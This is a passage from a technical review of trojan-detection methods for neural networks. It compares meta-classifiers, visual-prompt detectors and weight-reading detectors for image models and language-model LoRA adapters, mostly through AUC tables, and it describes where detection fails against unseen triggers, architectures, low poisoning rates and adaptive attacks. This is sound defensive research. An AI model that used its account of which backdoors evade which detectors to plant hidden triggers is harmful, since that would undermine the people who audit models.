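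*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, warns that defences tuned to compact, visible patches can fail badly on blended triggers, triggers hidden in an image's frequencies and triggers that differ for each image. This gives reason to expect that trained meta-classifiers will also struggle with unseen triggers, but it doesn't establish how they will do, because the warning is about defences in general, many of which explicitly assume a patch.

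Yang and colleagues tested this directly in 2025. Their detector, ArcGen, also tunes queries on a population of models, but it passes the outputs through extra layers meant to remove the influence of the network's architecture. For the trojaned half of their 1,536-model population, they used MNTD's method to make patch and blended triggers. These trojans had an average attack success rate of about 99% on MNIST and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes.

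They then tested ArcGen on SIG, WaNet and BppAttack, three attacks missing from the population. SIG puts wavy stripes over the whole image. For each architecture, they trained 256 trojaned models with SIG on MNIST, and 64 each with WaNet and BppAttack on GTSRB. The table gives ArcGen's AUC on the two architectures that were both in its population and in all these tests.

| Dataset | Trigger | In the population? | SENet18 | ResNet18 |
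|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Patch | Yes | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | Blended | Yes | 0.968 | 0.949 |
| MNIST | SIG stripes | No | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| GTSRB | Patch | Yes | 0.960 | 0.976 |
| GTSRB | Blended | Yes | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| GTSRB | WaNet warping | No | 0.966 | 0.994 |
| GTSRB | BppAttack colours | No | 0.997 | 0.996 |

ArcGen detected all three unseen attacks about as well as the covered ones. It scored almost the same on SIG's stripes as on blended triggers, which makes sense because the stripes are close to a blended trigger with a regular pattern, making SIG the mildest of the three changes. Even so, the litmus patterns of Kolouri and colleagues, trained on the same population, had a lower AUC on the stripes than on blended triggers (0.83 versus 0.90 on SENet18, and 0.77 versus 0.96 on ResNet18).

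WaNet and BppAttack change the image in ways the population doesn't include, so the high detection scores on them are more surprising. The scores are also harder to interpret, because these attacks change the training procedure as well as the trigger. Yang and colleagues explain that WaNet has a "noise" training mode and BppAttack uses contrastive and adversarial training, in both cases to make the trojan harder to detect. They compared these trojaned models with the clean models from their main experiment, so the two groups differ in how they were trained, and a detector may respond to that difference.

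The other detectors' scores make this more plausible. The litmus patterns had AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.68 on the covered triggers in GTSRB, but 0.84 to 0.93 on WaNet and BppAttack. MNTD, a baseline in the same experiment, had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on the covered triggers and at least 0.98 on the two attacks. A detector that scores poorly on the trojans it was trained on is unlikely to have learned a general sign of trojans that works better on warping. The networks with WaNet and BppAttack were more probably unusual in some way that made them easy to tell from the clean ones.

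An evaluator could settle this by training clean networks with WaNet's and BppAttack's procedures but without a working trigger, and running the detector on them. If the detector flagged these networks too, its high AUCs would mostly reflect the training procedure. It would still be useful for catching attackers who use the published procedures, but it might miss an attacker who planted WaNet's warping trigger by ordinary poisoning.

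### Training on a single kind of trojan

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, took a different approach with a detector called BProm. They trained it on only one kind of trojan and chose a feature that they expected many kinds to share. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train ten clean and ten trojaned shadow models on a small set of clean images. The trojaned models all have patch triggers like those in *BadNets*.
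2. Take images from an unrelated dataset, shrink them and surround each with the same border of adjustable pixel values. Keep the shadow model's weights fixed and adjust the border until the model classifies these images as well as it can. The border is called a visual prompt.
3. Feed several of the bordered images into the model and join its output scores into one feature vector.
4. Train a random forest to separate the vectors of clean models from those of trojaned ones.

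The defender finds a border for the target model in the same way, but with a search method that needs only the model's outputs.

The idea depends on how a network divides its internal feature space between classes. In a network with one target label, the trigger can send inputs from every other class to the target class, so the target class's region touches all the others. Huang and colleagues argue that this distortion makes it harder to fit an unrelated task onto the network, so the border works less well whatever the trigger looks like.

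BProm detected unseen triggers very well. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 1.000 on all eight attacks in the main test, including warping, colour reduction and triggers that differ for each input. On GTSRB, it scored 0.933 on warping and colour reduction and 1.000 on the other six. On Tiny ImageNet with ResNet18, the results table lists AUCs between 0.900 and 1.000, which average 0.979, although the paper's text gives the average as 0.899.

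Each of these AUCs comes from 30 clean and 30 trojaned models. A detector that flags none of 30 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, so an AUC of 1.000 is weaker evidence than it looks.

The tests with different poisoning rates are more informative. The table shows BProm's AUC on CIFAR-10 for the patch trigger, which was in its reference population, and for two triggers that were not. The adaptive blended attack is designed to evade defences that look for a separation between clean and poisoned inputs inside the network.

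| Trigger | Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (covered) | 0.2% | 71% | 1.000 |
| Patch (covered) | 5% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Blended | 5% | nearly 100% | 0.607 |
| Blended | 10% | 99% | 0.933 |
| Blended | 20% | nearly 100% | 1.000 |
| Adaptive blended | 5% | nearly 100% | 0.607 |
| Adaptive blended | 10% | nearly 100% | 0.909 |
| Adaptive blended | 20% | 100% | 1.000 |

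Huang and colleagues conclude that BProm detects trojans even at very low poisoning rates, but they show this only for the covered patch. For the blended triggers, detection at 5% poisoning was not much better than chance, although the attack worked almost every time, so an attacker would have no reason to raise the rate to 20%. Detection was likely weaker because less poisoning distorts the network less. Models with 5% poisoning reached 53% accuracy on the unrelated task with the border, compared with 40% at 20% poisoning.

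This is the clearest drop on unseen triggers in any of these tests, and it appeared only because the researchers varied the attack strength. MNTD's tests on unseen shapes report one AUC per shape, so they could not have revealed a similar weakness at low poisoning rates.

Huang and colleagues made some adaptive blended attacks with a 4×4 trigger that worked on only 1.6% of triggered inputs in CIFAR-10, yet BProm still had an AUC of 1.000 on the attacked models. It may be detecting the effect of wrong labels on the class boundaries, which could occur without a working trojan, or some other difference between the clean and poisoned models. Either way, the high AUC here cannot count as trojan detection, because the models hardly had a trojan.

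BProm also has weaknesses that MNTD does not share. It struggles with all-to-all attacks, on which MNTD scored at least 0.986. Huang and colleagues say that attackers have more control over the distortion in these attacks. They also report imperfect results for clean-label attacks, which poison only images already in the target class and leave their labels unchanged. Such poisoning may leave the class boundaries largely intact.

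Whether an attack is hard to detect therefore depends on the detector's features as much as on the reference population. Warping looks very different from BProm's patches, but it has one target label and so should distort the class boundaries in a similar way. An all-to-all attack can use the same patch as the reference models and still evade detection.

### What a wider population gains

The clearest evidence that trojaned examples help with attacks outside the population comes from comparing MNTD with its clean-only version.

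| Unseen attack | Clean models only | Clean and trojaned models |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-all, MNIST | 0.9709 | 0.9995 |
| All-to-all, CIFAR-10 | 0.7038 | 0.9862 |
| All-to-all, electricity | 0.9998 | 1.0000 |
| Parameter attack, MNIST | 0.5 or less | 0.9999 |
| Parameter attack, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 or less | 0.9887 |
| Latent attack, MNIST | 0.9883 | 0.9907 |
| Latent attack, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 or less | 0.9278 |

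The population contained none of these attacks, yet adding single-target trojans planted by poisoning to it turned a useless detector into a good one in three of the seven cases. What the meta-classifier learned from patches and blended patterns carried over to a new attack goal and new insertion methods. On the image datasets, these attacks all used patch-like triggers, so the comparison provides little evidence about triggers that warp the image or change its colours.

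There is much less evidence on training with several kinds of trojan instead of one. Huang and colleagues say that using more attack types to train BProm improves its accuracy "only marginally". But BProm already scored close to 1.000 on most attacks, so it had little room to improve, and its feature was chosen so that one kind of trojan would be enough for training. The result may not apply to MNTD, whose queries are tuned to the trojans in the population. Repeating the test with a wider population on blended triggers at 5% poisoning would be more informative, because BProm has plenty of room to improve there.

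Adding more models with the same kind of trojan also helped BProm. With one clean and one trojaned shadow model, its AUC on unseen blended triggers in CIFAR-10 was 0.667. It rose to 0.874 with five of each and 1.000 with ten of each. A larger population can therefore improve detection of an unseen trigger, at least when the detector's feature works for both triggers. On ResNet18, preparing the version with 20 shadow models took 4.8 hours.

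Widening a reference population can also make it larger, which makes the effect of widening hard to isolate. If a builder adds 256 warping models to 256 patch models and the detector improves on a third kind of trigger, the improvement may come from the variety or just from the extra models. A fair comparison would keep the total fixed, for example by training one detector on 256 patch models and another on 128 patch and 128 warping models, then testing both on input-specific triggers. Yang and colleagues did not vary the triggers in their population in this way, and Xu and colleagues did not measure the gain from widening theirs.

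Newer collections of models could support such a test. Wang and colleagues made 288 object detectors in 2026, covering three types of attack, with 18 models per type for each combination of two datasets and two architectures. A researcher could train a trojan detector on two of the attack types and test it on the third. With so few models per type, only a large effect would show up.

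## Controlled tests on unseen datasets and architectures

When only the trigger is new, the target model usually has the same classes and layers as the reference models. If the target model was trained on another dataset or has another architecture, its features may not mean the same thing as those the detector was trained on, or the detector may be unable to take them as input.

### What ties a detector to its reference models

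A detector that uses a model's outputs depends on the model's set of classes. MNTD's ten queries give 100 numbers for a digit classifier but 430 for a classifier of GTSRB's 43 traffic signs, and a meta-classifier built for 100 numbers cannot take 430. Even when two datasets have the same number of classes, the same input to the meta-classifier can have different meanings. The 31st number is the fourth query's score for the first class, which is "0" in MNIST and "aeroplane" in CIFAR-10.

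The architecture changes the values in this list but not its length. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that different architectures give different outputs for the same queries even after training on the same data. Their clean traffic-sign networks also ranged in accuracy from 92% for a small convolutional network to 97% for ResNet18.

Detectors that read weights depend less on the task and more on the architecture. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for adapters, which are small files of weight changes that a user adds to a large language model. The detector computes 16 statistics for each attention head (a unit that language models repeat many times in every layer) in each of three versions of the weight change. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 features. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads and would give 76,800,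 with no natural way to match its heads to those of the smaller model.

A detector can avoid this by keeping less detail. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarises an adapter in 20 numbers. These can be computed for any model with the usual attention matrices, but their typical values can still vary between models.

### Substitute training data

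Xu and colleagues tested whether MNTD works when the defender has no data from the target's dataset. They trained the shadow models for MNIST on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, after enlarging its images from 16×16 to 28×28 pixels. For CIFAR-10, they used Tiny ImageNet and hand-picked ten of its 200 classes to correspond to CIFAR-10's. The target models were the same as in their main test.

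| Target models | AUC with matching data | AUC with substitute data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 0.9977 | 0.9882 |
| MNIST, blended | 0.9999 | 0.9957 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.9195 | 0.8341 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.9545 | 0.9378 |

Only the drop on CIFAR-10 patches is large, at roughly four standard errors with 256 models of each kind. The shadow models transferred poorly to the original tasks, with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10, but this did little harm to detection in the other three cases.

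The defender may have had more substitute data than original data. USPS has 7,291 training images and the ten Tiny ImageNet classes have 5,000, whereas the defender's 2% share of the original datasets was 1,200 and 1,000 images respectively. If Xu and colleagues used all the substitute images, the extra data could have hidden part of the loss from the mismatch. The test is also easy because the defender knew the target's classes and found a dataset with close equivalents. Someone inspecting a classifier of rare medical images may not find such a dataset.

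### Litmus patterns

Kolouri and colleagues carried out the other early transfer tests, in 2019 and 2020. Their population differs from MNTD's because each trojan affects a single source class and its trigger comes from a fixed set of 20 small patterns. They used ten of the triggers in the reference models and the other ten in the test models. For traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, the two groups of models also shared no pair of source and target classes.

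The table shows the AUC on the unseen triggers. The comparison methods are untuned noise images and a variant of Neural Cleanse that knows the trigger's size.

| Dataset and type of network | Clean + trojaned models | Ten litmus patterns | Ten noise images | Neural Cleanse variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG | 900 + 900 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 500 + 500 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
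| GTSRB, VGG | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.58 | not run |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.54 | not run |

These results show that litmus patterns can work when the reference and test models have different triggers, although *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* describes the method as assuming a shared trigger. But the unseen triggers had the same size and style as the familiar ones, and changing the size lowered the AUC somewhat. In traffic-sign networks, five patterns tuned on 7×7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on 5×5 triggers, and five tuned on 5×5 triggers had an AUC of 0.80 on 7×7 triggers. When the sizes matched, five patterns had reached 0.88 on the VGG networks and 0.96 on the ResNets.

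Kolouri and colleagues switched off random units in the reference models during tuning to make the patterns less dependent on one architecture. They then tested patterns from a fixed VGG or ResNet population on 600 VGG-like and 400 ResNet-like networks with random depths and widths. They report that the patterns still worked but lost some sensitivity when the test networks were of the other type, and they recommend training on the type the defender expects to inspect. They published these results only as curves, without AUC figures, so the loss is hard to quantify.

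### Leaving out one architecture at a time

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on unseen architectures using models that classify ImageNet photographs as dogs or cats. They left out one of the six architectures at a time and trained the meta-classifier on the 320 shadow models of the other five. The meta-classifier then scored 32 target models of the missing architecture, 16 clean and 16 with trojans from the jumbo distribution. The defender had 2,000 of the 20,000 training images and the attacker had 10,000.

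| Architecture left out | AUC | Pairs in the right order, of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.8125 | 208 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.8203 | 210 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8398 | 215 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.8594 | 220 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.8789 | 225 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.8984 | 230 |

Each AUC rests on only 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the resulting standard error (SE) for an AUC of A with n_T trojaned and n_C clean models:

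SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_T − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_T · n_C)

Here Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates the chance that two random trojaned models both score higher than one clean model, and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) the chance that one trojaned model scores higher than two clean ones. For ResNet-18, A² = 0.660, Q₁ = 0.684 and Q₂ = 0.728, so

SE² ≈ (0.152 + 15 × 0.0241 + 15 × 0.0683) / 256 ≈ 0.0060, and SE ≈ 0.077.

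The 95% interval for ResNet-18's AUC is about ±0.15, so the true value could be between 0.66 and 0.96. The best and worst architectures differ by 0.086, which is less than one standard error of the difference, so the ranking in the table means little. The average AUC of 0.85 is more reliable and is well above chance.

Xu and colleagues did not report MNTD's score on this task when the population includes the target's architecture. If that score were 0.86, the unfamiliar architecture would have made almost no difference, but if it were 0.99, the drop would be large. MNTD scored 0.92 on CIFAR-10 patches, but that test used ten classes and 4,096 shadow models, so its result can't replace the missing score.

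### A harder test with the same detectors

Yang and colleagues compared MNTD, litmus patterns and their own detector, ArcGen, on familiar and unseen architectures. Their reference population contained 512 models each of a small convolutional network, SENet18 and ResNet18. The unseen architectures were MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The table gives the average AUC on patch triggers for the three familiar architectures and for the three unseen ones.

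| Dataset | MNTD, familiar | MNTD, unseen | Litmus, familiar | Litmus, unseen | ArcGen, familiar | ArcGen, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

On traffic signs, MNTD fell from good detection to little better than guessing. This is the largest loss in any controlled test of MNTD, far larger than the losses on unseen triggers.

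ArcGen's performance dropped less because its training discourages features that reveal the architecture. A small network learns to identify the architecture from the output of ArcGen's extra layers, while those layers and the queries are trained to prevent this. Training also penalises differences between the features of models that have the same trojan but different architectures. Yang and colleagues also set random weights in the reference models to zero, much as Kolouri and colleagues switched off units.

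Removing both penalties lowered ArcGen's AUC on traffic-sign patches from 0.94 to 0.59 for MobileNetV2 and from 0.84 to 0.51 for ShuffleNetV2, while its AUC on seen architectures stayed above 0.85. ArcGen's advantage on unseen architectures therefore comes mainly from these penalties.

Yang and colleagues then varied which architectures went into the population. ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 were never among them. These are some of the results for traffic signs:

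| Architectures in the population | MNTD on ShuffleNetV2 | MNTD on EfficientNetB0 | ArcGen on ShuffleNetV2 | ArcGen on EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, SENet18 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Small network, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Small network and those three | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

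Both detectors did much better when the population included MobileNetV2, probably because EfficientNetB0 uses the same kind of building block and ShuffleNetV2 uses a related one. A defender may therefore gain more from one architecture similar to the target's than from several dissimilar ones.

Adding the small network to the other three architectures made detection worse in all four columns, even though it added 512 reference models. Yang and colleagues note that more architectures don't always help and leave the reason to future work. A plausible explanation is that the small network's outputs differ so much from those of modern architectures that the queries become a compromise between the two.

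This may also explain why MNTD did so much better in the dogs-and-cats test, whose population had five architectures, all standard image networks. Without the small network, MNTD's scores of 0.82 and 0.68 are closer to the 0.85 it scored in that test. The dogs-and-cats test also had only two classes, which leaves less for an unfamiliar architecture to disrupt.

For patches on CIFAR-10, ArcGen's AUC averages 0.88 when computed separately for each of the six architectures but is 0.80 when their models are pooled, probably because its scores tend to be higher for some architectures than for others.

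### New classes and new architectures together

A real target model may have an unfamiliar architecture and also be trained on an unfamiliar dataset. Yang and colleagues tested this combination on ImageNet, with a reference population of ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 models. The target models had the same ten classes as the reference models in one version of the test and ten different classes in the other. The unseen architectures were SENet18, ShuffleNetV2 and three vision transformers, which are designed quite differently from the convolutional networks in the reference population.

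| ArcGen's average AUC on patch triggers | Same ten classes | Ten other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Three familiar architectures | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Five unseen architectures | 0.86 | 0.78 |

New classes alone barely lowered the average. The unseen architectures lowered it more, and both changes together brought it down to 0.78. MNTD's corresponding averages with ten other classes were 0.82 on familiar architectures and 0.66 on unseen ones.

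The small loss from new classes is encouraging for detectors that use a network's outputs, because the order of the classes was arbitrary here. The meta-classifier must have relied on signs of a trojan that don't depend on which object a class stands for. But both sets had ten classes. ArcGen can't inspect a network with 12 classes until the defender retrains ArcGen for that number, which Yang and colleagues list as an open problem.

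### Detectors that read weights

Most tests of weight-reading detectors from 2026 use adapters for language models. The common kind, LoRA, stores each weight change as the product of two thin matrices. The width of those matrices, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that make a language model flag malicious prompts. Some were given trojans that let a prompt through if it opened with a certain phrase. The weight-based detector measures the size of the change to each weight matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and uses only the standard deviation of those sizes. This perfectly separated clean from trojaned adapters in a set of 34 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model.

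The same statistic had an AUC of 0.65 on the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. Lelle found that the adapter's random starting values affected the larger model's weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The test had only four clean adapters and 19 trojaned ones. Some of the trojaned adapters had just three poisoned examples in their training data, so weak trojans may account for part of the drop.

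On Llama 3.2 1B, a model from another family, the AUC was 0.56. The six adapters were perfectly separated by the mean of the sizes rather than their standard deviation. With three clean and three trojaned adapters, an unrelated statistic would separate them perfectly one time in ten, so this is weak evidence for replacing the standard deviation with the mean. A defender who must choose a new statistic for each base model also needs labelled adapters for each model.

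The adapter's rank affected the cut-off in a similar way. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the statistic still perfectly separated trojaned from clean adapters at ranks 8 and 32, but the cut-off set at rank 16 missed every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is easy to fix because the rank is listed in the adapter's configuration file.

Lelle's other detector puts test phrases in front of prompts and measures how often they change the model's answer. Cut-offs set on the 1.5B model worked unchanged on the 7B model and on four Llama adapters. All of these models answered "injection" or "benign", which suits a detector that reads outputs. However, the Llama trojan responded to the ordinary word "per" and the Qwen trojan to the rare term "RFC", so a set of phrases that finds one may miss the other.

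Pitzalis and colleagues trained a detector on thousands of adapters from a public collection and tested it under several kinds of mismatch between training and test adapters. The features include the eight largest singular values of each weight change, which measure the strength of the change's main directions, and summaries such as how much of the change lies in the strongest direction. The number of features is therefore the same at every rank. When they left one rank at a time out of training, from 8 to 2,048, the AUC was never below 0.96.

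Pitzalis and colleagues also trained the detector with one method of making adapters left out at a time. It had an AUC above 0.99 on unseen LoRA, LoRA+, QLoRA and DoRA adapters, but only 0.26 on unseen AdaLoRA adapters, where it usually rated trojaned adapters as less suspicious than clean ones. AdaLoRA shifts capacity between parts of the network during training, which they suggest gives its weight changes a different structure.

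When the reference population included AdaLoRA adapters, the AUC on new AdaLoRA adapters was 1.000. The features therefore distinguished trojaned adapters from clean ones, but the meta-classifier trained without AdaLoRA usually scored the clean ones as more suspicious. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC from 0.26 to 0.74, but a defender would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know to do this.

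An unseen attack can cause a similar failure. When Pitzalis and colleagues left one of four attacks on a news-classification dataset out of the reference population, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. But leaving out an attack called Alpaca reduced the AUC on that attack from 1.000 to 0.64, even though the detector had seen the same dataset with another attack.

*PEFTGuard* (2024), an earlier detector that reads the raw weight changes, scored between 0.80 and 0.88 on the four news attacks. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours, or almost three passes over the data, so it might do better with more time. The 20-number approach of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues was 100% accurate in their own test on new adapters for three base models. Pitzalis and colleagues tested a version with five features from a single layer, and it was close to chance even on attacks from its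 own training set. Its failure on unseen attacks is therefore weak evidence about transfer.

None of these results shows that a weight-reading meta-classifier trained on one base model works on another. Pitzalis and colleagues report AUCs of 0.99 or higher for five base models, including Flan-T5-XL and Qwen1.5-7B, but they tested on new adapters for architectures already in the training set. These scores support using the same recipe for every base model, with a separate population for each.

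## Populations fine-tuned from a shared starting model

A weight-based detector can compare two models weight by weight only if weights at the same position have the same function in both. This is usually true of networks fine-tuned from one public model, where a trojan appears in the small difference from the starting model, but not of networks trained from separate random initialisations.

### Random starts and public starts

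Much of the variation between networks trained from different random starts comes from the order of their neurons. A hidden layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orderings, and training is equally likely to produce any of them. The layer's 500th weight therefore belongs to a different connection in each network, and a classifier that compares it across the population gets mostly noise. Fine-tuning largely preserves the neuron order of the starting model.

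According to Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, partly because they wanted a difficult test. Fine-tuning models from a single source makes detection much easier because a trojan detector can look for odd behaviour in how a model has changed from the source. The evaluators used fine-tuning instead for object-detection models and for all the large language models.

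They also considered the harder test more realistic. But in the attack they describe, someone downloads a model from a public site such as Hugging Face, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it again under a similar name. The defender can probably get the original model too.

Fine-tuning was also common in TrojAI. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) report that all the image and language models in the rounds they used started from standard pre-trained networks, and only the reinforcement-learning agents started from random weights.

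### Linear weight classification, step by step

Huster and colleagues treat every weight of a network as a feature and ask whether a flat boundary can separate clean from trojaned networks. Their procedure has these parts:

1. Group the models by architecture and build one detector for each group. Leave out any weight tensor whose size varies within the group, such as the final layer of classifiers with different numbers of classes.
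2. Subtract the reference model, which is the public model that the whole group started from.
3. Normalise each tensor by dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries.
4. If the networks had random starts, sort the numbers in each tensor from smallest to largest.
5. Select 1,000 weights from the 25 best tensors, in the way described earlier for one TrojAI team.
6. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The only setting to tune is the penalty on large coefficients.

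Subtracting the same reference from every model shifts all the points by the same amount, so it does not by itself help a linear classifier. It does help when combined with normalisation, presumably because the subtraction comes first. Suppose one weight is 0.100 in the reference and 0.104 in both a clean and a trojaned model. Suppose also that the entries of the reference tensor have a standard deviation of 0.050, while the changes from fine-tuning have a standard deviation of 0.010 in the clean model and 0.004 in the trojaned one.

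If the defender subtracts the reference weights first, the feature is 0.004 / 0.010 = 0.4 for the clean model and 0.004 / 0.004 = 1 for the trojaned one. Without the subtraction, the reference weights dominate both standard deviations and the two features are almost equal, at about 2.04 and 2.07.

Sorting each tensor's weights removes the arbitrary order of the neurons. For example, tensors with entries (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3). The 500th feature is then the 500th smallest weight in every network. Sorting keeps all the values but loses track of which connection each one belongs to.

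The table compares the method with and without sorting. The first four rows cover models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a NeurIPS competition that released 250 labelled models per task. The other rows cover TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers from September 2022. The scores are AUCs on models held out of training.

| Networks | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
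| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI signs | Public model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, TrojAI signs | Public model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, TrojAI signs | Public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting makes the detector work in three of the four tasks with random starts, but it hurts when the networks share a starting model. The harm is less certain than the benefit, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on TrojAI's withheld test models from the same round. The unsorted method can also work with random starts, as it had AUCs of 1.00 and 0.89 in two rounds of TrojAI's reinforcement-learning agents trained that way.

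The individual weights contain far more information about whether a model is trojaned than their overall size does. In the September 2022 round, the average size of the weights did not separate clean from trojaned ResNets at all. A random forest that used the size of each tensor was 64% accurate.

### Without the reference model

The next table lists AUCs on the withheld test models of four TrojAI rounds, all of which used networks fine-tuned from public models. Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, while the competing teams generally tailored theirs to each round.

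| Round | Training models per architecture | With reference | Without reference | Without reference, sorted | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 72 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 40 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 40 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.93 |

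Without the reference, performance fell by 0.02 to 0.07 in the first three rounds. The drop was probably small because the training models were still fine-tuned from the same public model as the test models. Their weights cluster around those of the missing reference, which a defender could estimate by averaging the weights of the clean models.

A defender who cannot tell which public model a target came from may build the population from the wrong one. Positions in the population's models would then no longer correspond to the same positions in the target. Huster and colleagues did not test this case. Their results without sorting on randomly initialised networks suggest that the detector would do little better than guessing, though sorting might recover some of the lost performance.

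Subtraction also relies on the starting model being clean. If a public model already contains a trojan, every network fine-tuned from it may inherit the trojan, including the supposedly clean half of the population. Subtracting the public model would then remove most of the evidence of the trojan. Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a trojan can survive such retraining in a classifier for Swedish traffic signs.

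### New triggers and small populations

The February 2023 round is the only one in the table for which Huster and colleagues say that the training and test models had different distributions and triggers. The method failed in that round with or without the reference. The small population can't fully explain this, because the method scored 0.97 in the question-answering round, which had equally few models per architecture. Only one team had an AUC above 0.8 in the February round, and it reconstructed triggers instead of classifying weights.

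Huster and colleagues got a better result in a smaller experiment with their 400 randomly initialised Fashion-MNIST networks. They trained the detector on clean networks and networks trojaned with one trigger, then tested it on other clean networks and networks trojaned with the other trigger.

| Network | Trigger in training | Trigger in test | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
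| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The unsorted scores don't show how a new trigger affects detection, because the unsorted version also did poorly when the triggers matched. The sorted scores show that the detector can recognise a new trigger when the dataset, architecture and training recipe stay the same. The object-detection round changed more than the trigger, and its trojans also had varied effects, such as deleting or moving boxes.

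The method generally needs about 50 training models per architecture. In a TrojAI round with three language tasks and three architectures, each of the nine detectors had about 23, and many performed poorly. Huster and colleagues then added the round's test models to the population, giving each detector roughly 90, and scored the detectors on the remaining withheld models. Every detector had an AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was only 0.77. The extra models helped but did not solve the problem, even though these networks also came from public models.

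### Adapters contain only the difference

A LoRA adapter file contains only the change to a public language model, so the starting model's weights don't need to be subtracted. For each weight matrix it changes, the file stores two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the change.

Multiplying B and A helps a detector because the product has the same shape at every rank and doesn't depend on how training divided the change between them. The product's rows and columns also line up with the base model's neurons, so they don't need sorting.

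*PEFTGuard* introduces PADBench, a set of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters built to train and test the paper's detector. It is the largest collection of adapters described here. The researchers made each adapter by fine-tuning a public model on a random subset of a dataset, after poisoning 5% of the subset if the adapter was to have a trojan. The datasets cover film reviews, news, question answering and general instructions. The researchers kept adapters whose trojans rarely worked because they considered even occasional toxic answers a risk.

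The detector multiplies out the adapter's changes to the query and value matrices, two of the four weight matrices in each attention layer. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about a billion numbers. A convolutional layer reduces them, and a small neural network then classifies the adapter.

*PEFTGuard* was at least 98% accurate on new adapters of the kinds it had trained on, for all seven base models tested (up to 13 billion parameters). In a test with Llama-2-7B, 100 training adapters gave 97% accuracy and an AUC of 0.995, and 200 gave 100% accuracy.

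### Adapters with unseen attacks

Detectors did worse when they were trained on one attack and tested on another. The four attacks all made a news classifier label an article as world news. Their triggers were a fixed sentence, a rare word such as "cf", a particular sentence structure, and text rewritten in biblical style. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and AUC.

| Attack in training | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
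|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98%, 0.996 | 54%, 0.851 | 54%, 0.892 | 64%, 0.965 |
| Rare word | 50%, 0.670 | 100%, 1.000 | 50%, 0.722 | 50%, 0.662 |
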